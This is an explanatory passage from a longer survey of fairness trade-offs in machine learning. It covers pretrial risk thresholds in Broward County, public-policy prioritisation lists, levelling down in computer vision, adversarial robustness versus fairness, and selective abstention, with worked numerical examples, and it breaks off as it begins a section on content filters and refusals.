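Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, studied pretrial detention, where American judges often consult a risk score such as COMPAS. Let p be the probability that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and let c be the harm of one detention, measured in violent crimes. The utility of a rule is then

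utility = violent crimes prevented − c × people detained

Detaining one person adds p − c on average, so the best rule detains everyone whose risk is at least c and nobody else. If four detentions are as bad as one violent crime, c is 0.25 and the threshold is 25%. This calculation doesn't depend on a defendant's group, so the threshold is the same for everyone.

A fairness constraint changes that. Suppose a court has 100 defendants from each of two groups, with these invented risks:

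| Risk if released | Defendants in A | Defendants in B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 20 | 10 |
| 20% | 40 | 30 |
| 10% | 40 | 60 |

With a risk threshold of 25%, the court detains 20 people from A and 10 from B. It prevents 12 violent crimes, and the people it releases commit 24. Statistical parity with the same 30 detentions requires 15 from each group. The least harmful way to achieve this is to release five people from A with a risk of 40% and detain five from B with a risk of 20%. Each swap adds 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 crimes, so the five swaps raise the number committed by released defendants from 24 to 25, or by 4%. The court also releases people in A whom it considers twice as dangerous as some it detains in B.

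Predictive equality, which requires equal false positive rates, has a similar effect. The single threshold detains 15% of the harmless people in A and 7% of those in B. Four or five swaps bring both rates to between 11% and 12% and lead to about 0.9 more crimes.

Within each group, the best rule still detains the riskiest people first. This is obvious for statistical parity but needs an argument for predictive equality. Suppose the court detains three people in A with a risk of 20% and releases four with a risk of 40%. Detaining the four instead of the three leaves the false positive rate unchanged, because each set includes 2.4 harmless people on average. The court now detains one more person but prevents 1.6 crimes on average instead of 0.6, which is a gain because c is below 1. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that such an exchange can improve any rule that doesn't use a threshold in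 each group.

They also consider conditional statistical parity, which requires equal detention rates among defendants who share certain "legitimate" characteristics, such as the number of prior convictions. The best thresholds then depend on both the group and those characteristics.

When risk varies smoothly, the first swaps hardly reduce safety, because they exchange people just above the common threshold for people just below it. Later swaps exchange people whose risks are further apart, so the total loss of safety grows roughly with the square of the number of swaps. Closing half of a gap therefore reduces safety about a quarter as much as closing all of it.

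### The price in Broward County

To estimate how much fairness constraints reduce safety in practice, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used records of 3,377 Black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida. They trained their own model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years, using every recorded feature except race. It ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS, with an AUC of 0.75 against 0.73. For each constraint, they then looked for the thresholds that satisfied it and prevented the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants. The table gives averages over 100 random splits of the data into training and test sets. "Low risk" describes defendants who would have been released under the single threshold.

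| Constraint | Share of detainees who are low risk | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% |
| Predictive equality | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional statistical parity | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold, however, detains Black defendants at more than twice the rate of white defendants (40% versus 18%). The disparity is similar among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime (32% versus 14%).

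These figures imply that about 55% of the defendants were Black. In a group of 3,377, statistical parity would therefore release about 180 Black defendants who are detained under the single threshold, and detain about 180 white defendants in their place. The 9% is the difference in violence between these two groups. The calculation includes the victims of that violence only as a number of crimes.

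More Black than white defendants in the data have high predicted risks, partly because more of them have prior arrests, so the single threshold produces these gaps. The gaps could remain even if the groups had equal base rates. If everyone in one group has a risk of 20%, while half of another group has a risk of 5% and the other half 35%, both groups have an average risk of 20%. Detaining everyone above a 25% threshold would still mean detaining half of the second group and nobody in the first.

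Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a dishonest official who wants to release every white defendant. The official predicts risk carefully for Black defendants but gives every white defendant the white average of 20%, then applies a 30% threshold for detention to everyone. The scores are calibrated, but every white defendant falls below the threshold and is released. A common threshold therefore treats people alike only if the scores use equally good information about each group.

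### Arrests, later harms and alternatives to jail

The 9% estimate relies on arrest data, and police may be more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same crime. Suppose police make an arrest for 60% of violent crimes by Black defendants and 40% of those by white defendants. An arrest risk of 20% then corresponds to a crime risk of about 33% for a Black defendant and 50% for a white one. In that case, a lower threshold for white defendants would reduce both violence and the racial gap.

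Corbett-Davies and colleagues reply that this problem is smaller for serious crimes. They cite Skeem and Lowenkamp, who found that the racial make-up of people arrested for violent offences matched what victims and offenders report. This supports using violent arrests as the outcome. But prior arrests, which help to predict that outcome, include arrests for minor offences, which depend more on policing. If a prior arrest is weaker evidence of risk for a Black defendant than for a white one, a model that ignores race will misjudge some people's risk. Adding race to the Broward model did not improve its AUC, which suggests that these errors are small there, although AUC measures only how well a model ranks people by risk.

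The time periods don't match either. Pretrial detention prevents crimes only until the trial ends, but the data count arrests over two years. Detention therefore probably prevents fewer crimes than the model implies, although the percentage differences between rules may be about the same.

The utility also leaves out what happens after release. Russell (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems*, cites a study in which only 55% of people had any income in the year after incarceration, and another in which contact with the juvenile justice system doubled the likelihood of arrest as an adult. If each detention causes r later crimes on average, the best rule detains people whose risk is at least c + r. When r is the same for everyone, the court should detain fewer people but still use a single threshold. A group should have a higher threshold only if detention does more lasting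 damage in that group, and then two thresholds are best for safety even without a fairness constraint. Russell raises this possibility by asking whether a false positive harms Black people more, given their long over-representation in the justice system.

The loss of safety also depends on treating jail as the only way to prevent crime. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that such dilemmas arise because researchers study a single decision in isolation. He recommends reducing both the social inequalities that raise one group's risk and the harm to people who receive an unfavorable decision. Corbett-Davies and colleagues themselves suggest community supervision in place of jail. Because supervision is less harmful than jail, c would fall and the court would flag more people, and the gap between 32% and 14% might not shrink. But a wrongly flagged person would have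 to report to an officer instead of losing a job or a home.

Some evidence suggests that courts can detain fewer people without releasing riskier defendants. In a Virginia experiment that Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite, randomly chosen agencies adopted supervision guidelines based on a risk tool. Defendants at these agencies were nearly twice as likely to be released as defendants at other agencies, and those released were less risky on average.

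### When the list offers help

Many public programmes use predictions to decide whom to help. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) examined four tasks in which an organisation could help only a fixed number of people, properties or projects.

| Task | Places on the list | Base rate | Groups compared |
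| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail, Johnson County, Kansas | 500 | 12% | Race |
| Housing inspections, San José, California | 500 | 43% | Income of the neighbourhood |
| Support for pupils at risk of dropping out, El Salvador | 10,000 | 25% | Age relative to school year |
| Help for teachers' crowdfunding appeals, United States | 1,000 | 24% | Poverty of the school |

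The fairness goal was an equal true positive rate, so that people who needed help had the same chance of getting it in each group. Without a correction, the chosen models in Johnson County identified white people who needed help at 1.4 to 2 times the rate for Black people who needed help.

The researchers corrected this by giving each group its own threshold, as in Broward County. They set the thresholds on one period's data and tested them on the next. The ratio between Black and white people's rates came close to 1, and in all four tasks precision (the share of the list that truly needed help) changed by less than one percentage point, or fewer than five people on a list of 500. None of the changes was statistically significant, though that alone would be weak evidence because each test compared only five to ten time periods. In Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the study, Ghani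 said that a system can be both accurate and fair.

The loss is smaller in Johnson County than in Broward County even when both are measured in the same units. About 58% of the people on the Johnson County list returned to jail, so losing one percentage point would mean finding less than 2% fewer of them. In Broward County, if the single threshold identified half of the future violent offenders, a 9% rise in crime by those released would mean preventing 9% fewer crimes.

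Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two conditions that keep the loss small. The first is a short list. Near the top of a ranking, many people on either side of the threshold need help, so a swap usually replaces one person in need with another. The lists covered about 3% of pupils in El Salvador and 11% of properties in San José, whereas the Broward rules detained 30% of defendants. However, precision in Johnson County hardly changed at any list length the researchers tried, so length may not be the main reason. The second condition is that the model predicts about equally well for each group. When it does not, equal rates require larger shifts in the thresholds, as in the earlier exam example.

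Results for small groups were less stable. Hispanic people made up about 11% of each Johnson County cohort, and the ratio of their true positive rate to that of white people varied considerably between periods. Choosing the best model separately for each group made this worse, because a model that looked best on so few people often did less well on new data.

Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, attribute the conflicting findings to the choice of fairness measure. In their view, requiring statistical parity tends to reduce accuracy, while requiring equal error rates often reduces it little or not at all. They cite a bound by Zhao and Gordon, which follows from counting. If a system flags a share q of a group whose base rate is p, its error rate for that group is at least the difference between q and p. When q is the same in two groups, as statistical parity requires, their error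 rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

The reoffending rates for COMPAS are 51% and 39%, so that minimum is 12 percentage points in total. Tools that predict reoffending already make more errors than this, so the bound does not show that parity would make them worse. The Broward results also fit Dai and Xiao's explanation poorly, because equalising the false positive rates still raised violent crime by 7%.

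An organisation may not need exact equality. Dai and Xiao report that Bell and colleagues found many models that came close to satisfying several supposedly incompatible fairness measures at once, in tests on 18 real datasets. One would expect this if the last few swaps reduce safety the most.

### Computer vision: equality by making more mistakes

In Broward County and Kansas, places are limited, so a decision that leaves one person worse off leaves another better off. Software that examines photographs or scans has no such limit, so it can be levelled down, meaning that one group loses and no other group gains, as with system W in the first section.

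Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found that leveling down is common. They tested published fairness methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, by having neural networks recognise 13 attributes such as glasses or a smile. The groups were men and women, as labelled in the dataset. The table gives average miss rates before and after adding each method. The starting rates differ because the methods were built on different networks.

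| Method | Better-served group | Worse-served group | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FairMixup, which trains on blends of images | 19.1% → 52.2% | 27.1% → 55.7% | 8.0 → 3.6 points |
| A penalty for unequal scores | 26.1% → 43.9% | 38.7% → 47.7% | 12.5 → 3.8 points |
| Synthetic images | 26.1% → 29.6% | 38.7% → 38.8% | 12.5 → 9.1 points |
| Reweighting | 27.7% → 32.6% | 42.9% → 40.3% | 15.2 → 7.7 points |
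| A separate output for each group | 27.7% → 24.4% | 42.9% → 34.0% | 15.2 → 9.6 points |

FairMixup more than halved the gap, but it also doubled the miss rate of the worse-served group.

The researchers attribute the problem to how well large networks learn their training data. Such a network makes almost no errors on the training images, so its error rates across groups are already nearly equal and a fairness penalty has nothing to correct. The gap appears only on new images, where it comes from differences in variance. A method that doesn't measure its effect on new images can still narrow the gap by disrupting training, because a system that guesses at random has equal error rates.

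Zietlow and colleagues judged the methods mainly by accuracy, and every method lowered accuracy for the less accurate group. Their table also shows that giving each group a separate output reduced misses in both groups but increased false positives. That might be a good exchange when misses matter most, for example if the attribute were a tumour.

The same distinction matters for the researchers' own remedy. They generated new training images by blending similar photographs, and added more of them for whichever group currently had the lower accuracy. This raised the less accurate group's accuracy from 90.1% to 90.4%, but the worse-served group's miss rate also rose, from 38.7% to 40.2%.

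### Why optimisation levels down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, describe another way levelling down can happen, even when training succeeds. Suppose a tool predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. A developer can lower the threshold for Black patients, which finds more of their cancers but also flags more healthy people. At some point the developer decides that more false positives are not worthwhile, although a gap remains. The developer can still close the gap by relabelling some white patients from high risk to low risk. This leaves more white patients untreated without helping any Black patients.

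Software set to equalise miss rates with the least loss of accuracy will usually lower the rate in one group and raise it in the other. Changing the predictions the model is least certain about reduces accuracy least, and both groups have some of these. Closing the whole gap by changing only one group's predictions would mean changing some that the model is more confident about, and more of those changes would be errors.

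In one study, researchers ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on census and credit data. In both cases, equality came partly from better results for the disadvantaged group and partly from worse results for the advantaged one. The researchers do not call this proof of levelling down, because the toolkits' outputs could not show whether the advantaged group's losses were needed for the disadvantaged group's gains. Fairness reports usually give only the difference between groups, which doesn't show which group gained or lost.

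### Minimum standards and the worst-served group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with "minimum rate constraints", under which every group must have at least a stated true positive rate, precision or selection rate. Making the better-served group worse does nothing to meet such a requirement. On census data about high earners, they raised the rate at which a model selected women until it matched the rate for men, without changing the rate for men. This cost more overall accuracy than the usual method of bringing the two rates together. (They show most of these results on training data, so performance on new people could differ.)

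Zietlow and colleagues instead recommend minimising the error rate of the worst-served group. This doesn't require an agreed standard, but it does require a limit on the other kind of error. Without a limit on false alarms, for example, a tool could avoid missing any cases by flagging everyone.

The invented example below compares these goals. Each group has 1,000 ill people and 9,000 healthy ones, and scores follow bell curves. In group A, the average scores of ill and healthy people are 2.5 standard deviations apart, but in group B they are only 2 apart, so the tool works better for A. As in the earlier example of weighing harms, a miss does 9 units of harm and a false positive 1, so the best risk threshold is 10%.

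| Rule | A: missed, wrongly flagged | B: missed, wrongly flagged | Harm in A | Harm in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same 10% threshold | 106, 951 | 159, 1,428 | 1,905 | 2,859 |
| Equal miss rates, least total harm | 131, 757 | 131, 1,710 | 1,936 | 2,889 |
| Equal miss rates by levelling A down | 159, 601 | 159, 1,428 | 2,032 | 2,859 |
| Equal miss rates by levelling B up | 106, 951 | 106, 2,040 | 1,905 | 2,994 |
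| No miss rate above 13% | 106, 951 | 130, 1,720 | 1,905 | 2,890 |
| Lowest worst-group miss rate, with as many false positives as the row above | 120, 832 | 120, 1,840 | 1,912 | 2,920 |

With these weights, every alternative to the common threshold harms at least one group and helps neither. Even levelling up hurts group B, because finding 53 more ill people means wrongly flagging 612 more healthy ones, or more than 11 for each extra ill person found. When both kinds of error harm the same group, a common threshold that reflects how serious each error is gives each group the least harm possible with the existing scores. Pretrial detention is different because a false positive hurts the defendant and a miss hurts the victim.

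Minimum standards are more useful when nobody has weighed misses against false positives. Many tools flag anyone whose risk is above 50%, which maximises accuracy. In this example, such a tool misses 355 ill people in A and 539 in B. Lowering B's threshold until the tool misses 355 there too adds 304 false positives but reduces harm in B from 5,012 units to 3,660. Mittelstadt and colleagues have this situation in mind, since they argue that missing a cancer is much worse than an unnecessary scan. A developer who agrees should first choose a better threshold for everyone. Reducing B's misses further then needs another justification, such as evidence that a miss does more harm in B.

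A minimum standard and a worst-group objective also distribute errors differently. The tool produces the same total number of false positives in the last two rows. The standard requires no further change to A once B's miss rate reaches 13%. The worst-group objective keeps moving false positives from A to B until the miss rates are equal, so 14 more people go undetected in A and ten fewer in B. This makes A worse off, but it is not levelling down on miss rates, because B gains.

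In their largest experiment, Zietlow and colleagues divided 160,000 training images into four groups, by sex and by whether the person had the attribute the classifier was meant to detect. The errors within each group were therefore either all misses or all false positives. Adding synthetic images to improve the least accurate group raised its accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1% but lowered overall accuracy from 87.4% to 85.8%. Adding the same kind of images without targeting a group left both figures almost unchanged.

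A minimum standard and a worst-group objective both allow large inequalities. If the standard is a miss rate of at most 20%, a tool that misses 2% of cases in men and 19% in women passes. A worst-group objective that does not require making other groups worse off also allows any gap that remains once results for the worst-served group can't be improved further.

### The egalitarian reply

Strict egalitarians hold that inequality is bad in itself, so such a gap concerns them even if closing it would help nobody. Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with this view using a case from Christiano and Braynen, in which a lifeboat will sink unless one of its three passengers goes overboard. If only equality mattered, it would be better for all three to drown than for two to survive.

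Few egalitarians accept that conclusion. Most are pluralists, who value equality alongside welfare. A pluralist can say that levelling down makes an outcome better in one respect but worse overall. On this view, equal miss rates count in a tool's favour, but the additional undiagnosed cancers count more heavily against it. Critics deny that levelling down makes an outcome better even in one respect, because they hold that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone.

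Another reply is that people can gain from equality even if a system becomes no more accurate for them. Unequal treatment can make the people it favours arrogant, undermine the self-respect of others, and make it harder for them all to live together as equals. If patients know that a hospital's tool works badly for people like them, they may feel that the hospital values them less. But levelling down can give people the same impression. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them. The closure applied to Black and white residents alike, but it showed that the city preferred having no public pools to integrating them. The US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971.

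The purpose of levelling down can matter as much as its result. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had settled whether same-sex couples could marry. Gay and lesbian residents saw the temporary suspension as support for their cause, even though it did not allow them to marry.

Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that AI developers could apply similar pressure by withholding or degrading a tool that works badly for a disadvantaged group. The best-served customers are often the most numerous or powerful, so their losses would give the seller a reason to fix the problem. In medicine, some patients would be diagnosed late as a result, and later improvements to the tool could not undo that harm. The tactic also works only if people know about the degradation and someone can repair the tool. A toolkit that lowers one group's results to satisfy an equation,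 without disclosing it, meets neither condition.

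## Do robustness training and abstention protect every group?

Some measures that developers adopt purely for safety also shift errors from one group to another. Robustness training teaches a model to keep working when someone disturbs its inputs. Abstention lets a model pass uncertain cases to a person. Both can improve a system's average results while barely helping, or even harming, the people it serves worst.

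### Training on attacked images

A change too slight for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify an image. The usual defence is adversarial training. For each training image x with correct label y, the software searches for the disturbance δ, no larger than a limit ε, that most increases the model's loss. It then adjusts the model to classify the disturbed image correctly. Training therefore minimises the average of

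max over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y)

*To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with equal numbers from ten classes. The attacker could change each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives the error rates on new images. Without adversarial training, attacks succeeded on every image in every class.

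| Class | Ordinary training, no attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Plane | 4.0% | 11.7% | 44.9% |
| Truck | 4.3% | 9.5% | 42.3% |
| Frog | 5.1% | 12.6% | 51.5% |
| Horse | 5.2% | 9.8% | 47.0% |
| Deer | 6.1% | 20.8% | 74.7% |
| Bird | 6.4% | 23.3% | 68.4% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
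| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |

Under attack, adversarial training helped every class, but it cut the error rate by 66 percentage points for cars and only 17 for cats. The gap between them rose from zero to 48 points. That zero was worthless, because the ordinary model got everything wrong. On undisturbed images, by contrast, every class did worse, and the gap between cats and cars grew from 9.5 points to 28.7. (The ratio of their error rates fell slightly, from 6.3 to 5.7, so the gap grew because errors roughly tripled in both classes.)

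Xu and colleagues found similar patterns with another network, with photographs of house numbers and with a defence that has mathematical guarantees. They treat the gaps under ordinary training as negligible, but Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found gaps in ordinary models on several datasets. Adversarial training tended to widen them. On photographs, the same classes did badly whichever network was used, so Benz and colleagues attribute the gaps to the data, such as the resemblance between cats and dogs. They also warn that an attacker can target the weakest class, which is dangerous if that class is pedestrians.

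### A model with two classes

Xu and colleagues explain the effect with two equally common classes, one more varied than the other. In a one-dimensional version with invented numbers, scores in the easy class average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and scores in the hard class average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. The system assigns every score above a cut-off to the hard class. An attacker can move any score by 1 in either direction.

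| Aim | Cut-off | Errors without attack: easy, hard | Errors under attack: easy, hard | Average: without, under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal errors without attack | 1.67 | 4.8%, 4.8% | 25.2%, 12.2% | 4.8%, 18.7% |
| Fewest errors without attack | 1.93 | 2.7%, 6.3% | 17.5%, 15.1% | 4.5%, 16.3% |
| Equal errors under attack | 2.00 | 2.3%, 6.7% | 15.9%, 15.9% | 4.5%, 15.9% |
| Fewest errors under attack | 2.42 | 0.8%, 9.8% | 7.8%, 21.5% | 5.3%, 14.6% |

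A shift of 1 is a full standard deviation for the easy class but only half of one for the hard class, so an attack pushes more easy cases than hard ones across the cut-off. The most robust rule therefore moves the cut-off away from the easy class and toward the hard class. Even when nobody attacks, this raises the hard class's error rate from 6.3% to 9.8%.

In this version the easy class gains, but on CIFAR-10 every class did worse on undisturbed images. Xu and colleagues account for this by adding features so faint that an attack can erase them. An ordinary model uses these features, but a robust one has to ignore them, so the error rate rises for both classes, and more for the hard one.

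Robustness can reduce accuracy for a rare class, as it can for a more varied one. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studies classes that are equally varied but not equally common. In one example, one class is 7.4 times as common as the other. Switching from the most accurate rule to the most robust one raises the rare class's error rate on undisturbed inputs from under 0.1% to 50%, while the common class's stays under 0.1%. This result assumes normally distributed data, and class imbalance has a different effect when extreme values are more frequent.

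### When a gap between classes is a gap between people

A gap in robustness between classes is a fairness problem when the classes are groups of people, as in software that estimates age from a face, but not when they are cats and cars. It also matters when only one class is people. For example, a detector that is easier to fool about pedestrians than about cars puts pedestrians at more risk than drivers.

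Groups can also differ in how often their members fall into the hard class. Suppose the hard class in the example is patients with a disease that affects 30% of group A and 10% of group B. Moving from the most accurate cut-off to the most robust one raises the number of ill people missed per 1,000 members from 19 to 30 in A, but only from 6 to 10 in B. The groups' miss rates remain equal, so the system still satisfies equalised odds.

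Finally, the same class may be harder to recognise in one group than in another. For example, children are harder for pedestrian detectors to recognise than adults are. Experiments on CIFAR-10 cannot show whether adversarial training widens such gaps, because the dataset's labels do not divide any class into groups of people.

### Fairness that makes attacks easier

The first row of the table shows that fairness can also reduce robustness. Equalising the error rates measured without an attack moves the cut-off from 1.93 to 1.67, where easy cases are denser, and raises the average error rate under attack from 16.3% to 18.7%. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* that this happens in the two-class model unless the attack is too strong or the classes differ too much in variety. The fair and robust cut-offs lie on opposite sides of the most accurate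 one. The fair cut-off is also closer to the data, on average, than any other cut-off between the two class averages, so smaller disturbances can push cases across it.

They then trained neural networks to classify photographs of faces by ethnicity or age bracket, so each class was a group of people. They used these tasks only as a demonstration, and note that predicting such characteristics from a face raises deep ethical concerns. They added a penalty for differences between each group's loss and the average loss. As they strengthened the penalty, the gaps between groups shrank, but the models made more errors and the images lay closer to the decision boundaries. The share of images that a model classified correctly before an attack but incorrectly after it was up to 9% larger than without the penalty.

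Their remedy is to limit how much a single image can affect training. Ordinary loss functions penalise a wrong answer more the further it lies on the wrong side of the boundary, so a few extreme cases from a varied group can drag the boundary towards the other group. The "ramp loss" caps the penalty at 1:

loss = min(1, max(0, 1 − y f(x))), where y is +1 or −1

Fair models trained with this loss were less vulnerable, though Tran and colleagues expect it only to reduce the conflict.

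The conflict is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it depends on which errors the developer equalises. In the example, equalising the errors *under attack* puts the cut-off at 2.00. That rule withstands attacks better than the most accurate rule and makes only slightly more errors when there is no attack. The proof also assumes that each group is one of the classes being predicted. If both groups contain ill and healthy people, the boundary does not separate the groups, and a fairness penalty does not necessarily move it closer to the data.

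### Remedies for uneven robustness

The obvious remedy, taken from methods for class imbalance, is to give more weight to the class that does worst. When Benz and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose by about 7 points for cats but fell from 48.8% to 40.2% overall, so the other nine classes must have lost an average of about ten points each.

Xu and colleagues' method, Fair Robust Learning, starts with an adversarially trained model and measures each class's errors on held-out images, separating errors made without an attack from those that only an attack causes. If a class's error rate exceeds the average by more than, say, 5 points, the method increases the class's weight in training or trains it against larger disturbances. In a test on deer images, increasing the weight alone reduced the errors that attacks caused but increased errors without an attack. Larger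 disturbances avoided this, and combining the two lowered the worst class's error rate under attack from 82.7% to 69.5%. The average under attack also fell, from 56.4% to 52.7%, but the average without an attack rose from 15.5% to 17.0%.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue in *DAFA* that such methods take resources from the wrong classes. Models usually mislabel attacked images of cats as dogs or other animals, seldom as trucks. Cats were the hardest class when the researchers trained a model on cats and four other animals, but the easiest when they trained it on cats and four kinds of object. Their method therefore shifts weight, and the size of the training disturbances, from easier classes to the harder ones that resemble them. The table gives accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, averaged over several runs. CFA, an earlier method, adapts the strength of the training attack to each class.

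| Method added to adversarial training | Average | Worst class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.8% | 21.3% |
| Fair Robust Learning | 44.7% | 25.8% |
| CFA | 50.8% | 27.6% |
| DAFA | 49.1% | 30.5% |

DAFA raised accuracy on the worst class by nine points while lowering average accuracy by less than one point. Fair Robust Learning did worse here than in its own paper, which used a different attack and a different form of adversarial training. On a harder dataset with 100 classes, DAFA left the worst class almost unprotected, raising its accuracy only from 1.3% to 2.3%.

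### Measuring the gap in existing models

Developers can also check how well a finished model protects each class. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) scores each class by estimating the average disturbance that a model is guaranteed to withstand, based on how much more confident the model is in the correct answer than in the next best one. The paper covers 22 published models, most of them from 2019 to 2021. Cats were the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and dogs were the weakest in the other four. Two of the five ImageNet models had at least one class with a score of 0.000.

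Shah and colleagues report that models with higher average scores tend to have larger gaps between their best and worst classes, and see this as a tension between robustness and fairness. Their own results suggest a more favourable reading. On CIFAR-10, Wu2020 has an average score of 0.105, and its classes range from 0.047 to 0.158, a gap of 0.111. Gowal_extra averages 0.480 on the same dataset and has a gap three times as large, but its worst class scores 0.288, well above Wu2020's best. Choosing Wu2020 for its smaller gap would leave every class less protected. Gowal_extra also has lower relative inequality, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes.

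The scores also depend heavily on a model's confidence. The models Wu2020 and Augustin2020 resist actual attacks about equally often (74% and 73% of the time), but their average scores are 0.105 and 0.488. Part of the link between high scores and large gaps may therefore exist because confident models have larger scores of every kind.

### Handing over uncertain cases

Confidence matters even more for abstention. Most systems that abstain do so when their confidence falls below a threshold, an idea that goes back to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in 1957. (A language model's refusal is similar, except that it usually passes the request to nobody.) Suppose that a system judges 900 people in group A and 100 in group B, with these invented results:

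| | A | B | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident cases | 679 right, 21 wrong | 36 right, 24 wrong | 715 right, 45 wrong |
| Uncertain cases | 140 right, 60 wrong | 26 right, 14 wrong | 166 right, 74 wrong |
| Accuracy on all cases | 91% | 62% | 88% |
| Accuracy on confident cases | 97% | 60% | 94% |

If the system abstains on the uncertain cases, its overall accuracy rises from 88% to 94%. But its accuracy for group B falls, and the gap between the groups widens from 29 to 37 percentage points. This happens because the system is right about B less often when it is confident (60%) than when it is uncertain (65%).

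Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in real models, using five datasets from which models are known to learn misleading shortcuts. In the CelebA photographs, for example, most blond people are women, so a model trained to recognise hair colour relies partly on gender. Blond men were under 1% of the training images. The model misclassified more than half of blond men, and its remaining answers about them became less accurate the more often it abstained.

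On another dataset, where the task was to predict whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half of the cases raised accuracy for every group of sentences. Accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group but from 77% to 95% for the second-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On chest X-rays, the worst group was patients with fluid around the lungs but no chest tube or other device. The model's accuracy for these patients rose at some abstention thresholds and fell at others. These patients most need a diagnosis, since a chest tube usually means that doctors have already found the fluid. The researchers had selected the X-rays to strengthen the misleading link between devices and fluid, so the effect may be weaker in an ordinary hospital.

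Jones and colleagues explain the results with the "margin", which is the model's confidence, counted as positive when it is right and negative when it is wrong. Abstaining below a confidence of 1 removes every margin between −1 and 1. Suppose that margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1:

- If the average margin is 1, accuracy rises from 84% to 96%.
- If it is 0.25, accuracy rises from 60% to 68%.
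- If it is −0.25, accuracy falls from 40% to 32%.

For a group whose accuracy starts below 50%, the wrong answers form the larger tail, and abstention leaves mostly that tail.

As a benchmark, the researchers imagined a system that makes the same total numbers of right and wrong decisions but spreads its abstentions evenly across groups. In the worked example, B's accuracy on the decided cases would then be 78% instead of 60%. The real models did substantially worse than this benchmark on the worst group.

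Training the models to minimise loss on the worst-served group largely solved the problem. The groups then started with similar accuracy, and abstention generally improved accuracy for all of them. The method needs group labels during training but not afterwards.

Cooper and colleagues found only small gaps between groups when the system abstained on cases where models trained on different samples disagreed. Abstaining in these cases removes unstable predictions, but it would not catch a shortcut that all the models learn.

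### After the handover

Jones and colleagues measured accuracy only on the cases that the models decided, but a group's outcomes also depend on who decides the rest. In the worked example, the system makes 81 errors in A and 38 in B when it decides every case. If a reviewer judges 90% of the uncertain cases correctly in both groups, the system and reviewer together make 41 errors in A and 28 in B. The gap in overall error rates then narrows from 29 points to 23, although the gap on the decided cases widens. But if the reviewer is right about only 60% of the uncertain cases in B, B ends up with 40 errors, more than the 38 the system makes alone.

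In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) doubt that reviewers deserve this much trust. A loan officer cannot predict defaults any better than the model can, and may add their own biases. Applicants from groups with sparse credit records would go to manual review more often and wait longer. In the worked example, the system sends 40% of group B's cases to manual review, compared with 22% of group A's.

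Sargeant and colleagues propose "selective friction" instead, in which the reviewer always sees the prediction, with a yellow flag if the model is uncertain. In the example, the model is right about 65% of B's uncertain cases, so hiding its prediction withholds useful information if the reviewer would do worse alone. But people often follow a model's advice even when it is wrong, and they find uncertainty hard to interpret. Sargeant and colleagues prefer friction mainly for legal reasons and leave open whether it leads to better decisions.

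Another option is to change when the system abstains. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that abstention based on confidence falls hardest on small subgroups, about which a model has little evidence. Its method judges a small subgroup partly by the larger groups to which it belongs, and abstains only when the evidence rules out every consistent prediction. The paper also cites Schreuder and Chzhen, who showed in 2021 that a system forced to decide every case cannot always satisfy equalised odds, so some abstention may be necessary for fairness.

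*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that an institution could also use abstention as an excuse, citing uncertainty to avoid deciding on people it would rather not serve. Comparing how often each group's cases go to review, and how those cases end, would help expose this. In medical imaging, however, *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that benchmarks cover either fairness or the handover to doctors, but not both.

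## Do content filters and refusals treat groups equally?

Language models refuse some requests, and content filters delete comments or withhold images. Developers add both safeguards to prevent harm, but both can be unfair when they block harmless content, such as a gay man's post about his wedding, or let through an attack, such as a joke about disabled people.

False positives mostly hurt the people who wrote the content or whom it describes, while missed attacks hurt the people they target. A group can suffer from both at once, so a filter that is too strict about a group does not necessarily protect it.

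### One image filter, two verdicts

Hao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models*, proposed separate measures of safety and fairness for systems that turn text prompts into images. Safety is the "safe rate":

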